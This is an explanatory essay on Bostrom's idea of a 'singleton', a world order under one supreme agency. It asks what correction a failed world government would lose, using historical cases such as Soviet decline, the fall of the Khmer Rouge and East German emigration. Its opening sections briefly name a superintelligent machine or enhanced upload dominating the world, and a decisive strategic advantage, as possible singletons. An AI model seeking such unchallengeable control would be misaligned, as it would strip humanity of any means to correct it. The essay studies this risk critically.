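# Singleton risks: what a world without rival states would lose

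## What is a singleton, and what is Bostrom's objection to it?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, to discuss humanity's long-term future. The present world is not a singleton, because some two hundred states share it and none can overrule all the rest.

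The idea resembles proposals to unite humankind under one political authority, which go back to antiquity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. In the early fourteenth century, Dante argued that only a universal monarch could settle disputes between equal rulers. Critics have replied that such an authority is impossible, unnecessary or undesirable. Bostrom's objection is of the last kind. He thinks a singleton is feasible, even likely, and could bring large gains, but he worries about one that turns out badly. Everyone would then live under the failure, and no other state would remain to help end it.

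### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom requires the agency at the top of a singleton to have two powers. It must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations lacks both powers, since it cannot tax the world's population or stop a great power from defying it. A world government would also fail to qualify if rebels or breakaway provinces had a realistic chance of success, or if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The universe could hold many singletons at once if they were too far apart to have any causal contact with each other.

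A singleton could be a world government, with all humankind under one political authority, whether that government was a democratic republic or a dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than human minds, if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Another possibility is what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload", a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it became superintelligent, if it went on to dominate the world.

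Bostrom's oddest example of a singleton is a moral code with no ruler. The code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people accept it, and can monitor each other and punish breaches well enough, everyone else finds it in their own interest to join, and the code becomes universal. If it also prescribes enough to make world society act in a coordinated way, Bostrom counts it as a singleton. He takes the same view of a world in which all advanced cultures happen to converge on the same basic values. This stretches the word "agency" a long way, and it is hard to see how a set of shared values would levy a tax or draw a border. But it also means that a singleton could go bad without a tyrant, simply because everyone had come to hold the same mistaken values.

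A singleton also does not have to be uniform. It could contain many people with incompatible aims, as a liberal democratic state does. A superintelligent machine might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom therefore warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity, inefficiency and a tendency to expand its own powers.

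All these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem arises when parties acting in their own interest together produce a result that is worse for all of them, as when every fishing fleet takes a little more each year until no fish remain. Bostrom lists four such problems that a good singleton could solve: arms races with weapons that could cause extinction, a race to colonise space that uses up its resources, extreme inequality after one state or group gains a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that lead to a dystopia.

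Bostrom describes the note as a write-up of informal remarks that he published in 2002. He dates it to 2005, and the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed it in 2006. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a longer paper from the same year as the remarks, already contains both halves of the note. It suggests that perhaps only a singleton, a single independent agent at the top, could keep future evolution from favouring efficient competitors that do nothing we would value. But it also counts a stable and repressive world government among the ways humanity could lose its future for good.

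### The objection

Bostrom states the objection in two short paragraphs, and they contain two claims that are easy to run together.

One objection to a singleton is about scale. States can go bad too, but if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad".

The other is about correction. In a world of rival states, some processes limit the damage when a state fails. Suppose that one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Bostrom names five things that may then happen:

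1. Other states overtake it in their competition with it.
2. Other states invade it or intervene in its affairs.
3. Some of its people emigrate.
4. Technology and scientific knowledge from other states gradually reach it.
5. More flourishing societies elsewhere give its people a model for reform or revolution.

None of these five would operate in a bad singleton. This follows mostly from the definition, since a singleton has no rival states to compete with and there is no other country to emigrate to. The example of better societies is a partial exception, because people could still read about them in history books if the rulers allowed it. Bostrom is careful not to claim too much for the five. He offers them as examples, says that they limit "certain kinds of failures", and cites no historical case in which any of them worked. How much protection they give is a historical question, and if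 they give very little, a singleton would lose very little by lacking them.

The LessWrong post *Singleton*, which sketches a research programme on world government, raises the same worry, that a single regime would lack "rivals or safety valves". It raises but does not answer the questions of whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France across the Channel, and whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had had nowhere to go.

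### Why the claim about correction is a separate claim

A failure can affect the whole world and still be corrected. Suppose the voters of a democratic world republic elect a disastrous government. Everyone on Earth suffers, but at the next election the voters remove the government, without help from any other state. The election does not threaten the republic's supremacy, because the agency at the top is the republic and not the party in office.

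Bostrom's 2002 paper makes the same distinction in its classification of risks. He sorts risks by scope, the number of people affected, and by intensity, how badly each of them fares. A global risk may be "endurable", meaning that humanity can recover or find ways of coping, or "terminal". His examples of endurable risks include a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. Such a regime would be horrific, and could well be terminal for the groups it persecuted, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover. When he discusses repressive world government as a permanent catastrophe, he adds the condition that the regime is stable.

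A small society can also lack outside correction. *Singleton* proposes Tokugawa Japan, whose rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, as the most obvious case to study. It also suggests isolated villages and periods when the heart of the Roman Empire neither expanded nor faced a threat. A failure in an isolated village harms a few hundred people, but they may have no more outside help than the subjects of a world state. The post concedes that none of these cases fits well. Japan's isolation, for example, depended on other powers leaving it alone, and it ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

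Suppose that ten states of equal size each have an independent one-in-ten chance of being under a disastrous government at any given time. On average, a tenth of humankind then lives under disaster. If everyone lived under one government with the same one-in-ten chance, the average would still be a tenth, but the chance of everyone suffering at once would rise from one in ten billion to one in ten. Scale alone therefore makes the world's fortunes more extreme, which one may have good reason to dread, but not worse on average. Losing the corrective processes does make them worse, because disasters last longer. If pressure and example from abroad end a disaster after twenty years that would otherwise last a hundred, each disaster does about five times as much harm without them.

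Assuming that the ten states fail independently makes them look safer than they are. A pandemic, a financial crisis or a fashionable ideology can ruin several of them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate units fail at once from one shared cause. The two claims are connected here, because a state can get help only from neighbours able to give it, and if all ten failed together, none could.

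The five processes all come from outside, and a singleton has no outside. But the claim about correction also needs a premise that the claim about scale does not supply, namely that nothing inside a singleton would correct it. This is plausible for a bad singleton, because an agency that can prevent every internal threat to its supremacy can also stop a rebellion or silence a reformer, and a bad one would presumably want to. It is less plausible for a singleton with elections, courts and a free press, at least until it loses them.

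### Failure that can and cannot be undone

A single point of failure is a part of a system that brings down the whole if it fails, because nothing else can do its work. If an island town's only bridge to the mainland collapses, all traffic across it stops, while a town with three bridges would only have delays. A singleton is a single point of failure for government because there is no second government to take over.

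The islanders can rebuild their bridge, but after an irrecoverable failure, no process remains that could restore a good state of affairs. For example, no conservation effort has yet brought back a species after its last breeding pair died. Bostrom reserves the term "existential risk" for dangers of this sort to humanity as a whole, which would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become.

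Lock-in occurs when a regime, a set of values or an institution becomes so stable that it can no longer be changed. For example, a charity's founder might write into its deed that the trustees may never alter its purpose, in a country where no court will overrule him. This protects a good purpose, but it also keeps the charity pursuing one that was foolish from the start or no longer suits the world. Lock-in is therefore one way a failure can become irrecoverable, and the one that matters most for a bad singleton, under which people may go on living for a very long time. Bostrom gives the example of a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and then uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent insurrection. In 2002 he thought outcomes of this type, where humanity survives but never develops further, were much less probable than sudden extinction.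 He gave "substantial probability" to a related group of outcomes, which includes a repressive world regime that achieves an advanced future but realises only a small part of the good it could contain.

Bostrom's objection differs here from older ones. Kant, whose warnings about a universal monarchy the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, feared a "soulless despotism" that would crush the germs of goodness. But he expected it to lapse into anarchy eventually, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. A government too remote to make its laws felt would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The bad singleton he describes is dangerous because it governs effectively. Whether an actual world government would resemble his picture or Kant's depends a good deal on technology, and Bostrom says only that a future singleton "might be perpetually stable".

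### Bostrom's qualifications, and how likely he thinks a singleton is

Bostrom does not treat the objection as decisive. He thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce the hazard. But this precaution depends on the continued goodwill of the singleton it is supposed to guard against.

Bostrom adds two other considerations that are largely unrelated to the corrective processes. First, some singletons would have extra layers of bureaucracy. Whether the resulting waste would exceed the gains from coordination depends on the form of government, the available technology and how severe the coordination problems are. Second, an attempt by one nation or group to create a singleton by force could do great harm if its opponents had significant power. Rousseau raised a similar doubt in 1756 about a federation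 of Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that only a revolution could establish one, and that it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages. Bostrom points out, however, that in some situations trying to prevent a singleton could be the harmful and risky course.

This matters more if a singleton is coming anyway. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He gives no specific probability or date.

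One of his reasons is a historical trend towards larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies. The last step is the weakest, because member states can generally leave such bodies, which therefore lack the supremacy that is part of the definition. His argument from technology is stronger. Improved surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence could all make central control easier, although widespread cryptography could make it harder. A breakthrough might also give one agency a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely. The agency could then use that lead to keep everyone else from catching up.

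Or people might come to want a singleton. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and Bostrom thinks another catastrophe on that scale could speed up the creation of a stronger institution. But if the drawbacks and risks of a singleton outweigh its benefits, he says, people may see this in time, and their "enlightened resistance" would make one less likely to form.

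## How do war and economic competition limit the damage of a failing state?

Overtaking and invasion, the first two of Bostrom's five processes, depend on rivals strong enough to threaten a badly governed state. When they work, a failure that at first hurts only the population comes to endanger the rulers too.

### How a state falls behind, and why its rulers might care

Suppose a government puts all farmland under state managers who gain nothing from a good harvest. Output grows more slowly than it could, but people may not notice, because they have only their own past for comparison. Meanwhile, rivals that avoided the mistake pull ahead. If two economies start equal and one grows by 4 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, the slower economy will be about half the size of the faster after thirty-five years. The rival can then afford better weapons and more generous aid to its allies.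 The rulers of the slower state can reform, accept less influence abroad, or carry on and risk losing power to a foreign army or to their own people.

The chain is most likely to break at the step where a country's poverty is supposed to worry its ruler. A dictator can live very well in a poor country, so he needs some reason to mind that his neighbours are richer. For a long time that reason was war. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war", meaning that rulers who could not raise taxes and armies lost their territory to those who could. But Cederman, Girardin and colleagues argue in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* that this Darwinian process, in which war leaves ever larger and stronger states, does not extend to the twentieth century. By then weak states often survived, so their rulers needed some other reason to fear falling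 behind.

### The Soviet Union overtakes, then falls behind

Soviet central planning looked like a success for decades. Western estimates from the Cold War put Soviet output at about 40 per cent of the American level in 1955, 50 per cent in 1965 and 60 per cent in 1977. Many economists now think these figures are too high. Taken at face value, they imply that the Soviet economy grew about two percentage points a year faster than the American one from 1955 to 1965, and about one and a half points faster from 1965 to 1977. Anyone comparing the two systems' growth rates in 1960 could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that central planning was the better system.

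The Soviet Union then stopped catching up with the United States. Growth in Soviet output per worker fell from about 6 per cent a year in the 1950s to 3 per cent in the 1960s, 2 per cent in the 1970s and 1 per cent in the 1980s, and the gap began to widen again. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) compared Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 with that of other countries, after adjusting for how much each country invested and for its workers' education and skills. On this measure Soviet growth was the worst in the world, although some poor countries grew more slowly in absolute terms.

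Economists disagree about why Soviet growth slowed. Soviet planners relied on adding machines and buildings, and the rate of investment more than doubled between 1950 and 1987. Easterly and Fischer point out that Japan and South Korea relied on capital just as heavily and kept growing. They think the difference was that Soviet capital substituted poorly for labour, so each new investment added less than the last. A factory with one worker and one lathe, for example, gains little from a second lathe if nobody is free to run it. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen rejects diminishing returns as the explanation and blames disastrous investment decisions once the country had run out of surplus labour, and the transfer of research from civilian industry to the military.

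If Allen is right about research, rivalry helped cause the failure that it later exposed. The Soviet Union tried to match the armed forces of a richer opponent, so scientists worked on missiles instead of improving machine tools. Easterly and Fischer find some evidence that defence spending contributed to the failure, although they call the effect modest. A singleton would have no such opponent, so this cause of stagnation might be weaker.

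The gap did eventually change policy. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985 and first tried to speed up growth within the planned economy, then loosened the planning. He also cut the cost of the rivalry. He signed a treaty with the United States in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, announced in 1988 that he would reduce the army by half a million men, and in 1989 let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its rulers lost power.

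Competition does not explain all of this. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the Soviet collapse under the "succession problem", the tendency of oppressive regimes to loosen or fall apart after a leader goes. Another general secretary could have seen the same growth figures and chosen repression. Competition gave Gorbachev a strong reason to reform, but growth had been slowing for about 25 years before a leader acted on it. The correction also damaged the economy, with output falling in almost every year from 1989 until 1999.

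### Regimes that foreign armies ended

An invasion can bring down a regime much faster than economic competition can. Foreign armies toppled the regimes in Germany in 1945 and in Cambodia and Uganda in 1979, but only after those regimes had done great harm.

The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years. They murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people, and it took more than five years of war to remove them. The Soviet Union alone lost some 27 million people. Afterwards, the western occupiers helped build a stable democracy in their part of Germany, while the Soviet occupiers set up a communist dictatorship in theirs, which lasted until 1989.

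The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that took Cambodia's capital in April 1975, killed about a quarter of the population in less than four years. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and reached the capital within two weeks. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) notes that Vietnam installed a government of its choice but claimed no territory beyond a cluster of disputed islands. The invasion ended the mass killing, but Vietnam then kept troops in the country for about ten years to fight Khmer Rouge guerrillas, and China, the Khmer Rouge's ally, attacked Vietnam in reprisal. Most governments refused to recognise the new rulers and let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations, which helped what remained of the regime to survive.

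Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, and some estimates put the number killed under his rule as high as 300,000. His troops occupied a strip of Tanzania in late 1978. The Tanzanian army drove them out and went on to take the Ugandan capital with Ugandan exiles in April 1979. The war was a heavy burden for Tanzania, one of the poorest countries in the world. Uganda fared little better afterward, because a disputed election in 1980 led to a civil war that may have killed as many people as Amin had.

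All three regimes had attacked their neighbours. Germany invaded Poland, the Khmer Rouge raided Vietnamese villages, and Amin tried to annex Tanzanian land. None of the governments that fought back did so mainly to save the regimes' domestic victims. It is hard to think of a government that would have stopped the Khmer Rouge if they had left Vietnam alone.

### How often states die, and which ones

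The three cases were chosen because the invasion succeeded, so they cannot show how reliably conquest removes failing governments. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses the term "state death" for when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Fazal, a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world had about a third as many states then as it has now. If that means roughly sixty-five, the average state had about a one in two hundred chance of disappearing in any given year. At that rate, a population waiting for a conqueror to remove its government would usually have waited a very long time.

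The average could be misleading if conquerors mostly took badly governed states. But *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found only a tenuous link between a state's power and how long it survived. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared the other would take the territory first. Poland shows that war does not always reward good government. It adopted a reforming constitution in 1791, Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

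After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. Fazal credits a norm against taking other states' territory by force, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter made law. Others doubt this explanation. Using new data on attempted conquests, Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that attempts to seize parts of states remained common. Governments now tend to take a small, thinly populated area with no garrison and hope that nobody will fight over it. He concludes that they are mainly trying to avoid war rather than respecting borders.

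Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) widens the sample to include "territorial contenders", which control land and people as states do but lack diplomatic recognition. He finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its death. A chapter of the book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, finds that the drop in deaths of recognised states after 1945 disappears when the developed world is left out. In his data, states that win wars do not survive longer, but the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) says in its notice of the book that defeat raises the risk of death. Both could be true if losing a war endangers a state but winning one does not help it survive longer.

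This dispute matters less for Bostrom's argument than it might seem, because whatever protects states from conquest also protects badly governed ones. Fazal cites work by Boaz Atzili on "border fixity", which suggests that secure borders free the leaders of weak states from preparing to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army against his neighbours. When the threat of invasion fades, a ruler in his position has little reason to care that other economies are growing faster, so being overtaken economically also puts much less pressure on him.

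The norm that protects states from conquest may now be weakening. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, argues that it is crumbling and gives Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a leading example. But the older record suggests that more conquest would do little to correct failing states, since the victims would probably again be states in vulnerable locations, not necessarily badly governed ones.

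### What happens after outsiders replace a government

An intervention can replace a government without abolishing the state, as Vietnam's and Tanzania's did. Political scientists call this foreign-imposed regime change. *Forced to Be Free?*, by Monten and Downes, examined seventy cases from the twentieth century and found that democracy usually did not follow. Even interveners who sponsored elections and built new institutions had little success unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some earlier experience of representative government.

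The policy brief *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Downes and Monten, 2013) reports that states that underwent such regime change gained, on average, little democracy compared with similar states that had kept their governments. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. Removing a leader while leaving his institutions in place worked worst. West Germany and Japan, which optimists cite, were industrial economies with little ethnic division. In 1945 the Allies restored democratic governments that the Germans had pushed out of France, Belgium and the Netherlands, so these cases provide little evidence about whether outsiders can create a democracy.

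According to Downes and Monten, weak and poor states are the easiest to invade but the least likely to become democratic afterwards. The Iraq war that began in 2003 killed about 4,500 American military personnel and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and cost over $4.5 trillion, yet ten years later Iraq was barely more democratic than before.

However, democracy is a more demanding test than Bostrom's claim requires, since he claims only that intervention can limit the damage of a failure. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia did very little for democracy, because it replaced one communist dictatorship with another, but it stopped the government from killing a large part of its population. An average over seventy cases can hide a few like this one, in which the old regime was so terrible that almost any replacement would be an improvement.

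The evidence on violence is more damaging to the case for intervention, because a civil war can undo the benefit of removing even a murderous government. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) compiled cases from the past two centuries and found that imposed regime change makes both civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, a reprint of an essay by Downes, reports that more than 40 per cent of the affected states had a civil war within ten years. Not all of those wars can be blamed on the intervention, because outsiders often intervene in countries that are already unstable. But the war can also be part of the intervention. After Romania overthrew Hungary's communist government in 1919, the new regime killed about 5,000 supposed communists and sympathisers.

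States that intervene do not seem to gain much either. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke found that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target more often than it improves them. A government that knows this record has less reason to remove a bad government next door, even when the people there would benefit.

Two operations in 2026 began by removing a country's leader. The United States removed Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his vice-president took over (The American Conservative, *Trump Risks It All on Regime Change Abroad*, 2026). On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a campaign against Iran (Jackson, *An Unlearned Lesson*, 2026). They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, only weeks after a crackdown on protests had left thousands of Iranians dead, according to WTOP News' *Trump talks regime change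 in Iran after strikes* (2026). The American Conservative, which opposed the campaign, judged that the opening strikes had failed to collapse the regime. It is too early to know how either country will turn out, but Downes and Monten's results give little reason to expect democracy where the old institutions stay in place.

### When rivalry protects or spreads a bad system

States compete on strength, and a cruel government can be strong. Stalin's government starved millions of its own people in the early 1930s while building the heavy industry that later supplied the army that took Berlin. A regime can murder a minority or terrorise everyone without losing much economic output or any battles. Its rivals may even help it if they need an ally.

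Victory can also spread a bad system, since nothing guarantees that the better-governed side wins a war. Soviet troops helped to end Nazi rule and then imposed communist governments across eastern Europe. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded and installed a friendlier regime, so intervention by another state stopped a correction already under way. By the mid-1980s, according to 80,000 Hours, about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes. The United States backed the coups that gave the shah near-absolute power in Iran in 1953 and brought Augusto Pinochet to power in Chile in 1973, and both men ruled as dictators.

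Other states are far less likely to invade a failing state if it has nuclear weapons. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but no coalition has tried to drive Russia out of Ukraine in the same way. Fazal points to Russia's much greater power and its nuclear weapons, and thinks defending Ukrainian sovereignty is probably not worth a third world war. If other states will not fight a nuclear power over how it treats a neighbour, they are even less likely to fight it over how it treats its own citizens. The Kim family still rules North Korea, which is far poorer than South Korea and has had nuclear weapons since 2006.

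A nuclear arsenal does not stop a state from falling behind, though. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it broke up. Being overtaken by rivals limited the damage there because Soviet leaders wanted their country to remain a superpower and could see that it was running out of the resources to do so. North Korea's Kims appear to want mainly to stay in power, which takes far fewer resources.

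### Which failures the two processes correct

Being overtaken by rivals works best at correcting economic mismanagement in a large state whose rulers want to keep their country's rank, and even then it may take decades. Invasion can end a regime that attacks a neighbour if the neighbour or its allies can win and the regime has no nuclear weapons. Neither does much to stop a government that oppresses its people efficiently and leaves other countries alone.

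Foreign armies reached Berlin, Phnom Penh and Kampala because the governments there had attacked their neighbours. A singleton would have no neighbours to attack, so protection against that kind of aggression would be unnecessary. But the Khmer Rouge's prisoners were rescued because of a border conflict, and a world government's prisoners could not be rescued that way. Losing the economic rivals that can overtake a failing state would be less dramatic, but the effects would probably be more common. If one planning system had covered the whole world in 1975, its growth would still have slowed, but its leaders could not have looked at the American economy and seen how much better they could have done.

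## How do emigration, borrowed technology and foreign example help a failing state recover?

The other three processes on Bostrom's list do not depend on a war or an economic race, and can affect even a state that does not care about its rank among the powers. People leave a badly governed state, useful inventions reach it from outside, and its rulers or subjects learn that other countries do better.

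### What emigration does for those who leave and those who stay

Emigrants escape a bad government even if it never reforms. Their departure may also push the government to improve, because it loses their skills and taxes. Only this pressure can help the people who stay, and it is much less reliable than escape.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. Both can bring about reform, but exit can weaken voice if the people most likely to protest leave first.

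*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) treats exit and voice as a bargaining game in which rulers and citizens divide a benefit worth 1. If the citizens emigrate, they get q abroad and the rulers keep r. Because q and r add up to less than 1, both sides can gain from a deal that keeps the citizens at home. Disorganised citizens have no bargaining power, so the rulers give them q, just enough to stop them leaving. Organised citizens get q plus half the gain from a deal, or (1 + q − r)/2 in total, but bear the cost of organising. Organising is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than (1 − q − r)/2.

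Suppose r is 0.2. If life abroad is worth 0.2 to the citizens, they get 0.2 without organising and 0.5 if they organise, a gain of 0.3. If life abroad is worth 0.6, they get 0.6 without organising and 0.7 if they organise, a gain of 0.1. Rulers have to treat everyone better when life abroad is better, but citizens then gain less from organising. Now suppose an exodus would ruin the rulers, so that r falls to zero. With life abroad still worth 0.6, organised citizens get 0.8, and the gain from organising doubles to 0.2.

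Nobody emigrates in this model, because all citizens are alike and the rulers know exactly how much to concede. East Germany's rulers were much worse at judging this.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

Around 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images. About 330,000 of them left in 1953, the year Soviet troops crushed a workers' uprising. Zeitzeugen Brandenburg's *Fluchtbewegung aus der DDR und dem Ostsektor von Berlin 1950 bis 1988* (2025) gives a higher total of 3.85 million for 1950 to 1961. Only about two-thirds of those people seem to have registered through West Germany's reception procedure, which may explain most of the gap.

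Even the lower figure is about one in seven of East Germany's 1950 population of 18.4 million. About half of the emigrants were under 25, and many had worked in industry. The loss put heavy pressure on the government, which responded in August 1961 by building the Berlin Wall.

The Wall kept emigration from East Germany low for a long time. *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)*, from German History in Documents and Images, lists 21,356 departures in 1962 and 11,343 in 1983. The number who got through the border fortifications fell from 5,761 in 1962 to 160 in 1985. Many of those who left legally in the 1960s were pensioners, whom a government short of workers could easily spare.

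The government also learned to use emigration against its opponents. It pushed some of its loudest critics to go west, which Hirschman called "forced exit to reduce voice". It also released political prisoners to West Germany in return for goods, including 2,669 in 1985 alone. This fits a result of Gehlbach's model, in which rulers always want to suppress protest but may or may not want to stop people leaving. Cuba did something similar in 1980, when it let about 125,000 people sail from the port of Mariel, and its communist government outlived the Soviet one by decades.

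Hirschman thought the chance of leaving helped explain why East Germans protested so little after 1953, while Hungarians, Czechs and Poles rose against their governments. But East Germany also had no independent institution as strong as the Polish Catholic Church, and the Soviet Union was especially unwilling to tolerate dissent on the front line of the Cold War.

### Why emigration helped the protesters in 1989

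In May 1989 Hungary began dismantling the fortifications on its border with Austria. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) describes how 661 East Germans fled across it during a single event in August. Hungary opened the border completely on 11 September, and 15,000 East Germans reached the West within three days. Thousands more crowded into West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw until the East German government let special trains take them out. In 1989, 343,854 people left East Germany, more than eight times as many as in 1988.

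The protests grew at the same time. In Leipzig, police violently dispersed a crowd of 25,000 on 2 October. A week later 70,000 people marched, and the week after that 120,000. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and on 9 November the government opened the Wall. East Germans freely elected a new parliament in March 1990.

Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, tried to explain why emigration and protest suddenly reinforced each other after forty years of weakening each other. His main answer was that mass flight informed those who stayed. They saw that a government that had shot people for crossing the border could no longer stop tens of thousands from leaving, so it was weaker than it had looked. They also learned how many of their neighbours were as unhappy as they were and might join a march.

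The departures also provoked people who did not want to leave. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "we want out", but others answered "we're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman this meant that the government would not get rid of them. The effect probably had a limit. Gehlbach cites local data collected by Pfaff and Kim, in which protest rose with emigration at first but fell where emigration was very high.

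Emigration also hurt the people who stayed. By the autumn of 1989 hospitals, public transport and factories were so short of workers that the government sent in army units, but even these could not fill the gap. Bleiker reports Peter Thal's estimate that the country lost about ten billion marks of working potential for every 10,000 emigrants, or a million marks each. Most of them were young and had decades of work ahead of them, which may explain the high figure.

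East Germany is therefore good evidence that emigration can help bring down a bad government, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The emigrants could go to West Germany, where people spoke their language and the law already regarded them as citizens. They also needed Hungary to let them through and the Soviet Union to keep its troops in their barracks. For the previous 28 years, East Germany had responded to emigration mainly by guarding its border.

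### A borrowed invention: fertiliser in China

A stagnant state can also benefit from discoveries it would never have made itself. It can buy a machine, license a process or copy a design without repeating the failed experiments that led to it.

In 1913 the German company BASF opened the first factory for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Ammonia is the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, which greatly increases harvests. In the 1960s American engineers designed much larger and more efficient plants. China needed fertiliser badly. Its government had caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and the country then relied heavily on small plants that made a weak fertiliser. After President Nixon's visit in 1972, China ordered thirteen large plants from American, Japanese and European firms, and most were running by the end of the decade. China got these plants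 about sixty years after the first factory opened and a little over ten years after the modern design appeared.

Mao Zedong, who had ruled during the famine, was still in power when China placed the orders. Borrowed technology can therefore feed people without a change of government, but it can also help a bad government survive by hiding the harm its mistakes cause.

Cold War rivalry also slowed the transfer, because the United States banned almost all trade with China from 1950 until 1971. A well-run singleton would presumably have no embargoes and could spread an invention everywhere within a few years. But if it neglected a whole field of research, it could not buy the missing discoveries from anyone else.

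### What Chinese officials saw abroad

Deng Xiaoping, who became China's leading politician after Mao's death in 1976, sent the vice-premier Gu Mu to western Europe in the spring of 1978. Gu's delegation reported that one West German open-cast mine dug 50 million tonnes of brown coal a year with 2,000 workers, while China needed about 160,000 to dig as much. The comparison overstated the German advantage, because brown coal near the surface is easy to dig, but geology alone could not explain a gap of eighty to one. According to Table.Media's *Deng Xiaoping*, the findings deeply shocked the Chinese elite and made the break with Mao's policies possible. That December, the party leadership endorsed economic reform.

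China also began sending students to America. In a memoir in Sixth Tone, one of them remembers a Mao-era slogan that reading makes people stupid, and describes working in a foundry by day and reading library books at night.

It is hard to tell how much the trips persuaded anyone. Deng already wanted reform when he chose Gu, and he may have wanted the report mainly for arguing against colleagues who did not. Japan had been pulling ahead of China for decades without changing Mao's mind. The trips probably mattered because they reached undecided officials after the death of Mao, who would have punished them for changing course.

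China also had a military reason to look west. When Mao's successor as party chairman, Hua Guofeng, toured western Europe in 1979, he visited an electronics factory and farms, and Time reported that he spoke at length against the Soviet Union and in favour of NATO. Foreign example and fear of a rival both gave China reasons to reform, so the reforms can't be credited to either alone.

Foreign example did much to correct China's economic failure but very little to correct its political failure. The reformers chose to bring in foreign machinery and allow markets but keep one-party rule, and in 1989 Deng had the army crush the protests around Tiananmen Square.

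### What eastern Europeans learned in 1989

In eastern Europe, knowledge of better-run societies mainly influenced ordinary people. East Germans could compare themselves with West Germans every day, through television and visiting relatives. Berman argues in *Leaving Socialism Behind*, an essay strongly critical of socialism, that this comparison forced East Germany's rulers to borrow to prop up living standards. Output per head was still only about 56 per cent of the West German level, and the borrowing left the state weaker.

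But East Germans had known for decades that the West was richer, so this knowledge alone cannot explain why they revolted in 1989. That year they also saw that Poland and Hungary were reforming and that the Soviet Union was not sending troops to stop them. Poland, a poorer country with the same kind of government, may have been a more useful example to a would-be protester in Leipzig than the West was, because it showed that resistance might now succeed. If one government had ruled the whole bloc directly, the Poles could not have tried reform first.

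### Somin's case against world government

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin bases much of his case against world government on emigration and foreign example. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, but he opposes a world government because nobody could leave it.

Somin thinks that "voting with your feet" is in crucial respects better than voting at the ballot box. One ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. A family choosing between two countries will live with its choice, so it has good reason to find out which is better governed. Under a world government, people would have no other country to move to, and they could vote only as long as the government remained democratic.

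He also fears that a world government would stifle useful competition. States compete for investment, trade and productive workers, which gives them a reason to avoid ruinous taxes and try new policies. When an experiment works, as he thinks it did in nineteenth-century Britain and later in the fast-growing economies of East Asia, other states can copy it. He worries most about a global dictatorship, which would escape outside correction for the reasons Bostrom gives. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom he cites, thinks that comparison with freer societies abroad also turns a totalitarian ruler's successors away from the system.

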